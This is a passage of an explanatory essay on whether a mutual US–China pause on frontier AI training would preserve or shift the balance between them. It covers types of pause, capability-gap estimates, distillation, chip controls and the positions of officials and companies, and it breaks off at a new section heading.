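# How a mutual pause on frontier AI training would shift the balance between the United States and China

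## What a mutual training pause would stop, and where the two countries stand

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT is made in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Frontier training means runs intended to produce a model more capable than any that exists. The United States leads, through companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China follows, through DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and others. Under a mutual pause, or freeze, both countries would halt frontier training, but people and firms would keep using existing models.

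No mutual pause on frontier AI training is in force. The idea gained political relevance in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Leicht and Singer (2026) write in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the calls came then because AI systems were helping developers build better systems at an increasing pace, while safety measures kept failing. Any proposal for a mutual pause raises the question of whether stopping would preserve the current balance of power between the two countries.

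A mutual pause on frontier training might keep the balance between the United States and China where it is. But it would let other work continue, from algorithm research to chip manufacture, and the two countries are not equally strong in that work. Much of the writing on this subject concerns a different case, in which the United States slows down alone while China keeps training. Evidence about that case does not carry over directly to a mutual pause, because Chinese training would stop too.

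### Three versions of a pause

The word "pause" has no agreed meaning in this debate. Leicht and Singer mention that a standard could govern the capabilities of models, the allocation of computing power, or how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. Separating three versions of a pause makes it easier to assess the balance between the two countries.

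A *threshold pause* bans training runs that use more than a set amount of computation, measured in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations in the run). Companies could still do smaller runs, test new algorithms, and train models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation).

Where a pause sets its compute limit could matter a great deal. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels both figures speculative. Its estimates for two Chinese models of the same year, DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, are around 4 × 10²⁴. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have stopped those two American runs and allowed those two Chinese ones, though it would also have stopped Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, according to another speculative estimate. Chinese models have grown since, but an identical limit could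 still restrict one side much more than the other.

A capability limit has a similar problem. If the agreement bans only runs that would surpass the best existing model, China could still train models up to the American level without breaking any rule. An agreement meant to preserve the gap between the two countries would also have to cover these catch-up runs.

A *research pause* also bans capability research, meaning experiments with new model designs and training methods, including those that AI systems run themselves. Much of this work needs few chips, so outsiders would find it harder to detect than a large training run. Safety research continues, but the boundary between safety and capability research is blurred, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too.

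A *broad pause* also limits new ways of using existing models that make them more capable. A company can get more out of a finished model without retraining it by letting it work longer on each problem, connecting it to new tools, or running many copies together.

| Activity | Threshold pause | Research pause | Broad pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs above the compute limit | Stops | Stops | Stops |
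| Smaller runs and experiments aimed at new capabilities | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| New uses that raise what existing models can do | Continues | Continues | Limited |
| Serving customers with existing models | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Safety research | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Building chips and data centres | Continues | Continues | Continues |

Chip building continues in every column because none of these bans restricts hardware. Negotiators could combine any of them with a stockpile cap, a treaty limit on the AI chips each side may install or hold.

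Delaying model releases is another, separate policy. An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, distinguishes limits on compute or automated AI research from rules that require companies to do longer safety testing on finished models before releasing them. Under the testing rules, the public gets new models later, but capabilities inside the companies grow as fast as before.

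### Gap, lag and catch-up time

People often describe the distance between the two countries in months, which can mean different things. The *capability gap* is the distance between the two countries' best models on some scale of ability. The *lag* is how many months ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The *catch-up time* is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped improving.

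Most of what follows uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply it separates stronger AI models from weaker ones, then finds the score that best fits each AI model's results. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

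Suppose the leader's best model scores 160 and the follower's scores 153, a gap of 7 points. If the leader has been gaining 14 points a year, it scored 153 six months ago, so the lag is six months. If the leader now stops and the follower keeps gaining 14 points a year, the catch-up time is also six months. If the follower slows to 7 points a year, perhaps because it has no new American models to learn from, the catch-up time is twelve months.

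If both countries then paused for a year, the gap would still be 7 points, but the lag would rise to eighteen months, because the leader would have passed 153 eighteen months earlier. Neither side would have gained anything. The lag is not very informative during a pause because it grows by a month every month. The catch-up time is more useful, since it stays at six months unless something during the pause changes how fast the follower could move afterwards, such as more chips, better methods or new researchers.

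Even without a pause, the same gap in ability can also equal different numbers of months. Epoch finds that models without the newer "reasoning" training have improved by only 6 points a year. At that rate, a 7-point gap is a lag of fourteen months, while at 28 points a year it would be three months. A follower can therefore seem to be catching up, measured in months, because the frontier has sped up, even though the gap in ability has not changed.

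### How far behind China is

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch's index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Some of that spread comes from release dates. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored about 145 in July 2025, slightly above what Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about four months earlier. Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out later that year, also scored about 145, so by the end of December the lag had grown to roughly nine months. The scores also have error margins of several points, which is sizable compared with a gap of 7 or 8.

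The ChinaTalk article puts the gap between the two countries at nine months, two more than Epoch's estimate. Epoch dates models by public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The extra two months are a personal estimate with no calculation behind them, though increasing Epoch's figure seems right.

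The estimated lag is shorter when open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are compared with closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, with a gap of 8 points. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but the comparison is between open and closed models rather than between countries, and the four-month figure covers only a few recent months. Points also convert only loosely into months. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, 8 points should be about seven months of progress, not four. Models arrive in jumps, and the frontier was probably moving faster than its trend at the time.

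The most detailed newer figures are for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for it. That score implied the model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier, or 6.1 months using trend lines fitted to both countries' releases. The lag was only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, another popular combined score.

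The two indexes disagree because they test different things. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is good at those. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. scaling01 also suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Both companies began releasing those models in September, so the July figures reflect an older frontier.

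The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives a difference in score of 2.7 percent, which Rogelberg (2026) reported under the title *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*. Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast the scores are rising, and a small difference on an easy test may hide a large one on harder work.

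China's released models probably trail American ones by four to seven months, and the lag is somewhat longer if unreleased American models count. President Donald Trump claimed a much bigger lead in September, saying the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Estimates of catch-up time are rarer and less reliable. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, by March 2027, 11 months after its launch (with a range of about nine to 14 months). Moonshot's own trend, used in place of the national one, gave December 2026. Counted from mid-July, when Kimi K3 appeared, the two dates imply that China needed roughly five to eight more months. The projection assumes that Chinese progress continues at its recent pace, which China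 achieved while it had new American models to learn from. It also relies on a Mythos score that outsiders converted from Anthropic's own version of the index.

The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is much shorter, and IFP attributes most of the gap to distillation, a form of copying discussed later.

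The 16-fold ratio is an estimate for one moment, and new policy could change it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A training pause alone would not keep the ratio constant, since both countries could keep adding chips.

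### Where the talks stand

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI risks but not to limit training, an idea both have publicly rejected. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side, said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes him and urges both governments to discuss a slowdown anyway. The 2026 pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic were the companies' own decisions. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer read this partly as opposition to American containment, and think China's position could change if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

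At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' statements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it remained unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

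In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and he warned against "illusions" about their differences. The Straits Times' account, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), contains no commitment to slow down.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The understanding covers military use of AI and does not restrict training. In the same interview, Bessent said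 that American labs needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

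## The case that a freeze would lock in the American lead

According to this argument, a mutual pause that fixed the current ranking would favour the United States even if it bound both countries equally, because it would stop China from catching up just when many Chinese analysts expect it to.

Most Chinese critics attack the motives of Americans who call for slower development, and few set out the whole argument. The clearest statement of it is in an essay in The Brussels Times, published after the Washington summit in September 2026. According to the essay, a slowdown in American labs alone would handicap the United States, but one that also bound China "would freeze the race while the American lead still exists".

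### What Chinese officials and experts object to

On 14 September, two days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. He urged all parties to promote "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). In the remarks Xinhua reported, Guo did not claim that a freeze would lock in the American lead. A top Chinese security official came closer to that claim in an essay that weekend. He accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their AI advantages to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

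*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes two experts who spoke to the state-run Global Times. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety argument a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down, but that is a separate complaint, because the lock-in argument assumes that both sides stop. If American companies kept training while China stopped, their lead would grow.

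Researchers at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in Shanghai had responded to an earlier proposal by Anthropic. In June, the company published *When AI Builds Itself*, about AI systems that help develop their successors, and wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Anthropic said that well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop together, and that each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped.

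Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) relays the view that a pause would raise entry barriers for newcomers and prolong Anthropic's advantage. It notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before the report calling for a pause, and released two new models five days after it. This argument concerns companies, but similar reasoning could apply to countries. The researchers also doubt that anyone could verify a halt, since companies could claim to have slowed down while continuing internally, and more American AI work is moving onto classified military networks.

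These suspicions about motive may be correct, but they don't show which country would gain from a pause. Anthropic could want a pause for commercial reasons and still be wrong about its effect on the balance between the two countries.

### How a halt could favour the leader

The argument that a freeze would lock in the American lead depends on China already closing the gap. Suppose the United States leads by 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and gains 14 points a year, while China gains 16. Over two years the lead would shrink to 3 points, whereas a two-year pause would keep it at 7. If both countries were gaining 14 points a year, the pause would not change the gap, and if the United States were pulling away, the pause would help China.

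A training halt would not lift US chip controls. In May, the US Commerce Department reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. But Washington wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), these conditions raised Chinese fears of tampering, and China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. In November, Washington moved to tighten the controls. China could therefore enter a pause with far less compute than the United States and no assurance of more from abroad.

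American companies would also keep a large commercial advantage. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If the best models remained American throughout the pause, customers who needed them would have little reason to switch to Chinese ones.

This part of the argument is weaker for customers who want cheaper models. In the year before The Brussels Times essay, American models' share of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, fell from around 70 percent to roughly 30 percent. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5, about 36 times as much. If models stopped improving, price might matter more, and American companies could lose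 customers faster. But OpenRouter is only part of the market, and the essay notes that American labs still dominate the expensive end.

Finally, The Brussels Times essay argues that for China, a slowdown now would mean "accepting a ceiling just as its advantages become more clear" in electricity and manufacturing. China is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States, where local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

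A training halt would not stop China from building power plants and chip factories. Unless the agreement also capped chip stockpiles, China could save the extra capacity for when training resumed. It could not use that capacity for frontier training during the pause, which would matter more if the pause was long or had no clear end.

### Amodei's essay as the critics' main exhibit

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) gave Chinese critics their best evidence, because it combines slower development with measures against China. Amodei proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate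 with authoritarian ones, as far as possible and with attention to verification.

He proposes that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress," he writes. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

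Amodei urges the United States to refuse China advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and to act against chip smugglers and Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres, Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wants to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models without permission, and he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

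Amodei openly intends these measures to favour the United States, and he believes that if it carried them out well, they would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which quotes that passage, the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang calls the position contradictory because Amodei says global pacing requires China's cooperation while seeking to restrict China's chips, computing power and models.

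A Global Times editorial accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), a Spanish-language account. That overstates how fixed his sequence is, since Amodei writes that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

Amodei (2026) has kept the two policies together, though. His third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* is to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He reasons that a secure lead gives American companies room to work more carefully, as the Greek outlet InfoCom explains in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). On this view, the controls help the United States slow down without losing its lead, so Amodei's position is more consistent than Xiang allows. China would understandably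 object to having its own progress held back so that American companies can be more careful.

The essay is weaker evidence about a mutual pause, because Amodei expects the wider lead to come from export controls and action against copying, which the United States could pursue whether or not anyone slowed down. In Part 2, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

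Anthropic's May 2026 paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, comes even closer to the critics' language. In it, Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by acting against export control evasion and distillation. Here too, the lead would come from those measures rather than from a training pause. A freeze alone would hold the gap roughly where it is, while Anthropic wants a larger one. Chinese critics often conflate a freeze with tighter controls, but they have good reason to expect that Americans who propose a slowdown will also propose such controls.

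### Whether China would catch up without a pause

The evidence that the gap is closing is mixed. Global Times cites Stanford's 2.7 percent as the "overall performance gap". The Fudan paper on the Xi-Trump meeting specifies that the figure dates from March 2026 and comes from Arena, where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Like chess ratings, Arena ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between two of them is hard to interpret.

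In Epoch's index, Chinese labs' lag behind American labs grew in late 2025 before shrinking again by July 2026, so it has not declined steadily. It is impressive that Chinese labs have stayed close with far less compute, but this doesn't show that they are on course to overtake American labs.

The gap could also start to widen without a pause. Amodei claims that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are helping to build their successors. He runs one of the companies involved, so this is not independent evidence. But if he is right, and the companies with the most compute benefit most, the United States might extend its lead, in which case a freeze would protect China's position.

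The argument also weakens if China depends on continued American progress at the frontier. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese labs could not closely follow American work. The article is about a one-sided American slowdown, but the estimate gives a rough idea of how much Chinese labs might gain from following.

If China advances mainly by following the United States, it may stay a few months behind for as long as both countries keep training, so it would lose little relative progress in a pause. China might even prefer a pause to the most likely alternative, in which both countries keep training but the United States blocks most copying. The gap might then grow towards 13 or 14 months, whereas a freeze now would hold it at about half that.

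China's Commerce Ministry called the American accusations of distillation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. If Chinese progress is mostly homegrown and faster than American progress, China would lose much more from a pause. The lock-in argument is therefore most convincing to people who accept Beijing's account of how China has advanced.

### Chinese support for shared limits

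Chinese officials can oppose Amodei's plan and still support other limits. Before the May summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collects his remarks and those of several Chinese experts, whose views are not official policy. In September, the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

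Some of the same people and institutions appear on both sides of the debate. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said in September that Amodei wanted to protect his company's competitive advantage. In May, she had called for the two countries to cooperate on narrow issues where they clearly share a risk, including through exchanges on AI safety testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. She considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic. Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the existing understanding that humans must control nuclear weapons, first by bringing in other nuclear powers and then by agreeing on detailed red lines.

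Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre that criticised Anthropic's proposal, supports shared guardrails on matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems and AI in nuclear command, but her conditions are closely related to the lock-in worry. She wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States defines alone, and that security should not become a general excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or the movement of researchers.

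None of these proposals includes a halt to frontier training. Both countries could exchange test results, report incidents and agree on nuclear red lines while continuing to build better models, so China could take part without accepting second place. The proposals also leave the chip dispute unresolved. Fudan's researchers called chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks.

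## The case that a freeze would let China catch up

Many American officials and supporters of export controls fear that a pause would cost the United States its lead. Their strongest case rests on four claims. Chinese labs could copy American models that had stopped improving. American companies would probably obey an agreement because outsiders can watch them, while state-backed Chinese companies might train in secret. China's chip industry would have more time to mature. And the United States would miss its chance to turn a lead of a few months into a lasting one.

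Officials have mostly warned about a simpler case, in which the United States slows down and China doesn't. All four arguments can still matter when both countries stop, but some become much weaker.

### What American officials have said

On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for slower development, a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

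House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", but he did not object to companies slowing down on their own (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). A voluntary American slowdown would give China the same opening as a compulsory one, so Johnson may object to government control as much as to lost time. In March he had said that America would win if "government resists the siren song of control" (Fox News, *Johnson says US will win AI race*).

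Bessent has been the most insistent. He told the Economic Club of New York in June that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reports in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. He went further on 8 September, saying "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*.

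Bessent says the United States shouldn't pause because China won't, which is an objection to a one-sided halt. Johnson's warning also applies to a one-sided halt, since a moratorium passed by Congress would bind only American companies. Neither man explained how China would get ahead if it also stopped training.

Trump came closer to rejecting mutual limits at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, using his term for AI, according to Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. That seems to rule out a treaty that also bound China, but he was objecting to regulation in general and did not say who would gain from a treaty. Johnson was slightly more open to an agreement. He rejected a transnational agency but expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments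 to one another".

### Copying a leader that stands still

If American labs stopped training and Chinese labs continued, the American models would stop improving. At their recent pace, Chinese labs could match those models within months, and copying might get them there sooner. Copying would help less after that, because a model trained on another's outputs mostly learns what the other can already do, so Chinese labs would need advances of their own to pull ahead.

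American officials say this copying is already widespread. The FBI and two other security agencies said on 8 September that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was "potentially" aware of it, Bloomberg reports. Bessent told a House committee that "distill" was "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Beijing denies the accusations, which in any case don't establish how much Chinese labs gain from copying.

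Distillation could continue under a mutual pause. American companies would still be serving their existing models, so Chinese labs could keep collecting outputs, and a threshold pause, unlike a research pause, might let them train on those outputs. A low compute limit would make distillation harder, since Anthropic's *2028* (2026) notes that labs need a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively.

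Chinese labs also use American models as tools for their own research, according to Anthropic, and a pause that banned only training above a set threshold would leave them free to do so. Theft of a finished model's parameters would be even harder for an agreement to cover, because the thief gets the model without training anything. Chinese labs could therefore still gain ground by copying American models during a mutual pause, but how much would depend on what the agreement bans and how well American companies protect their models.

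### Whether both countries would comply

The worry that China would cheat while the United States complied applies only to a mutual pause, because China would have promised nothing in a one-sided slowdown. American officials rarely state this worry explicitly. Bessent's claim that China won't pause, for example, could mean that Beijing would refuse to sign, or that it would sign and cheat.

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) explains Amodei's view that a broad limit on the rate of AI development would be hard to achieve because each side could have an enormous incentive to defect. He thinks an agreement would need either strong verification or a scope so narrow that a violation would not bring an "existential military advantage". He applies this to both sides, whereas the argument in this section is that China could defect more easily.

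There is some reason to think a freeze would let China catch up, because violations might be easier to hide there. American labs operate in a country with a free press and independent courts, and their employees can speak out with less fear of the state than employees of Chinese labs can. As of last year, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results, according to Anthropic. That suggests Chinese labs are less open, but it is weak evidence of how they would behave under a treaty with inspections.

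American labs are also hard to observe, since they often keep their best models in-house. Outsiders can at least measure how capable China's open-weight models are, though this would not reveal a secret training run.

American chip policy could make Chinese compliance harder to check. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. Inspectors might get access to those data centres more easily than to ones in China. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Washington's November chip rule requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to get licences for the most advanced chips. If the rule works, Chinese companies will have less compute for a secret training run, but more of their training may move to places where outsiders cannot see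 it.

The damage from cheating would depend on how far a country could get before the other noticed. If the United States could detect a secret Chinese training run early and resume its own training, China's cheating would do it much less damage.

### More time for Chinese chipmakers

A pause would also give Chinese chipmakers time to work around American export controls. If only the United States slowed down, Chinese labs could train on new chips as soon as they got them. In a mutual pause, they would have to save the chips for later, and a stockpile cap could limit how many they saved.

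A pause would also give American chipmakers and their suppliers more time, so it would help China catch up in chips only if China's chip industry improved faster than theirs. Anthropic expects the opposite in the near term, citing an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If those figures are right, a pause of a year or two would leave China further behind in chips.

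A long pause is harder to judge. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Forecasts for 2027 don't show whether it could build its own within a decade. If it did, it might end the pause with far more of its own compute than it had at the start. The chip argument therefore still holds if both countries pause, but it is much stronger against a pause that lasts many years.

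### A lead the United States could not extend

The United States could lose from a mutual pause even if China gained nothing. Suppose the American frontier rises by 20 points a year and the Chinese frontier by 14. A 7-point American lead would grow to 19 points in two years, but a two-year pause would hold it at 7.

Anthropic argues that the American lead could grow because labs with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements to their methods. As models do more of the research, those labs can also use more capable AI systems to develop the next model, so an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage". The company thinks people may look back on 2026 as "the breakaway opportunity for American AI".

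This argument applies fully even if both sides pause. But it can't be right about the same period as the Chinese complaint that a freeze would lock in the American lead, because that complaint assumes that China would otherwise be catching up. Both sides could sincerely refuse a pause, each expecting to do better by racing, though at least one would be mistaken.

A pause might also only postpone the American breakaway. If nothing else changed, the United States could start extending its lead as soon as training resumed. To show that a pause would end that chance permanently, supporters of this view need one of the other arguments, such as those about copying or chip building, or some other reason the opportunity won't last.

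How damaging a delay would be also depends on whether AI competition has an end. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that one country will eventually win for good. Anthropic expects an ongoing contest with no finish line, so it considers the word "race" misleading. If Anthropic is right, starting to pull ahead two years later would be less damaging.

### How Anthropic thinks the lead could be lost

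In May, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened chip controls, hindered distillation and adopted AI quickly. Its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030.

In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese labs have kept distilling American models, renting chips abroad and using American AI in their own research, while Washington has loosened its chip controls and poorly enforced its limits on chipmaking equipment. Beijing has also adopted AI faster across its economy and military, which makes up for slightly weaker models. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres in many poorer countries, using older chips and cheap Chinese models.

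In the second scenario, the United States loses most of its potential lead without pausing. Anthropic does not discuss a pause in the paper, and its scenarios do not forecast the effects of one. They are useful mainly as a list of ways for China to catch up, and a training pause would leave several of them open. Chinese companies could still rent foreign chips, use American models for research and sell their own models abroad. But if both sides complied, neither could use any of this for frontier training until the pause ended.

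Anthropic is also a party to the dispute, since it competes with Chinese labs and accuses them of copying its models. It wrote the paper to argue for the policies in the first scenario, and it does not estimate how likely either scenario is. Its claim most relevant to a mutual pause is that a large American lead would make cooperation with China on safety more likely.

### Chip controls as bargaining leverage

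Supporters of export controls have built on this claim to argue for a way to obtain a pause. Beijing would compare any pause with what it expects from continued competition. If it lacks chips and expects to fall further behind, it has reason to accept an agreement that holds the gap steady. If Washington relaxed the controls first, China could hope to catch up by racing and would have little reason to stop. They conclude that the United States should ease the controls only as part of a deal, just as countries give up weapons under an arms treaty, not before signing it.

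This reasoning directly addresses a mutual pause, and some evidence supports its premise. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese labs have said they worry that China will fall further behind for lack of compute. A treaty, though, depends on whether Beijing agrees with them.

Bessent has made a similar argument about talks. In May he said he didn't think China would be discussing AI if it were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He repeated the point in New York in June and concluded that the United States had to keep its lead, according to *美财长大放厥词* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha. But he wanted to use the leverage from that lead to spread American practices and values in AI, and he didn't offer in either statement to trade chip controls for a halt in training.

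The administration's approvals of chip sales don't fit the leverage argument well. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved selling 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, all Nvidia H200s or a comparable AMD chip, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Approvals don't always lead to sales, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Still, none of Washington's reported conditions limited Chinese training. Bessent said in May that he didn't know about the H200 approvals and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department. In November he said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

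### How the pressure looks from Beijing

The same pressure could convince Beijing that a pause is another form of containment. Advanced chips have many civilian uses, so Chinese officials can see US controls on them as an attempt to hold back the whole economy. If Washington then proposed a halt to training, they might suspect the same aim. China would also have to trust Washington to ease the controls after Chinese labs had stopped.

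Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, said, "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance." He also suggested that China could use its control of rare earths against the United States, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Gao does not speak for the government, but Beijing applied this kind of pressure on 22 June when, Guancha reports, it restricted exports to ten American entities, including the rare earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth.

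Supporters of the controls reply that US chip restrictions, in place since October 2022, have already done most of their diplomatic damage, and that relaxing them now would restore little trust. Critics think even a partial reversal would restore some.

In November, Washington issued its new chip rule three days before Trump and Xi met, and the talks went ahead. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is a little evidence that chip pressure does not stop Beijing from discussing narrow risks. A training halt would require much more of China, particularly if Washington planned to keep the controls in place throughout.

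## The case that a verified pause can hold both sides in place for a time

Researchers who have drafted detailed plans for a mutual pause don't expect either country to win it. They argue that inspections could stop the United States and China from secretly getting ahead of each other, at least for some years, and that both would be safer than in a race. Two of these plans, published in 2025 and 2026, would still have the United States give up its lead, though each country would keep some assurance that the other could not suddenly pull ahead.

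### What the advocates expect to survive

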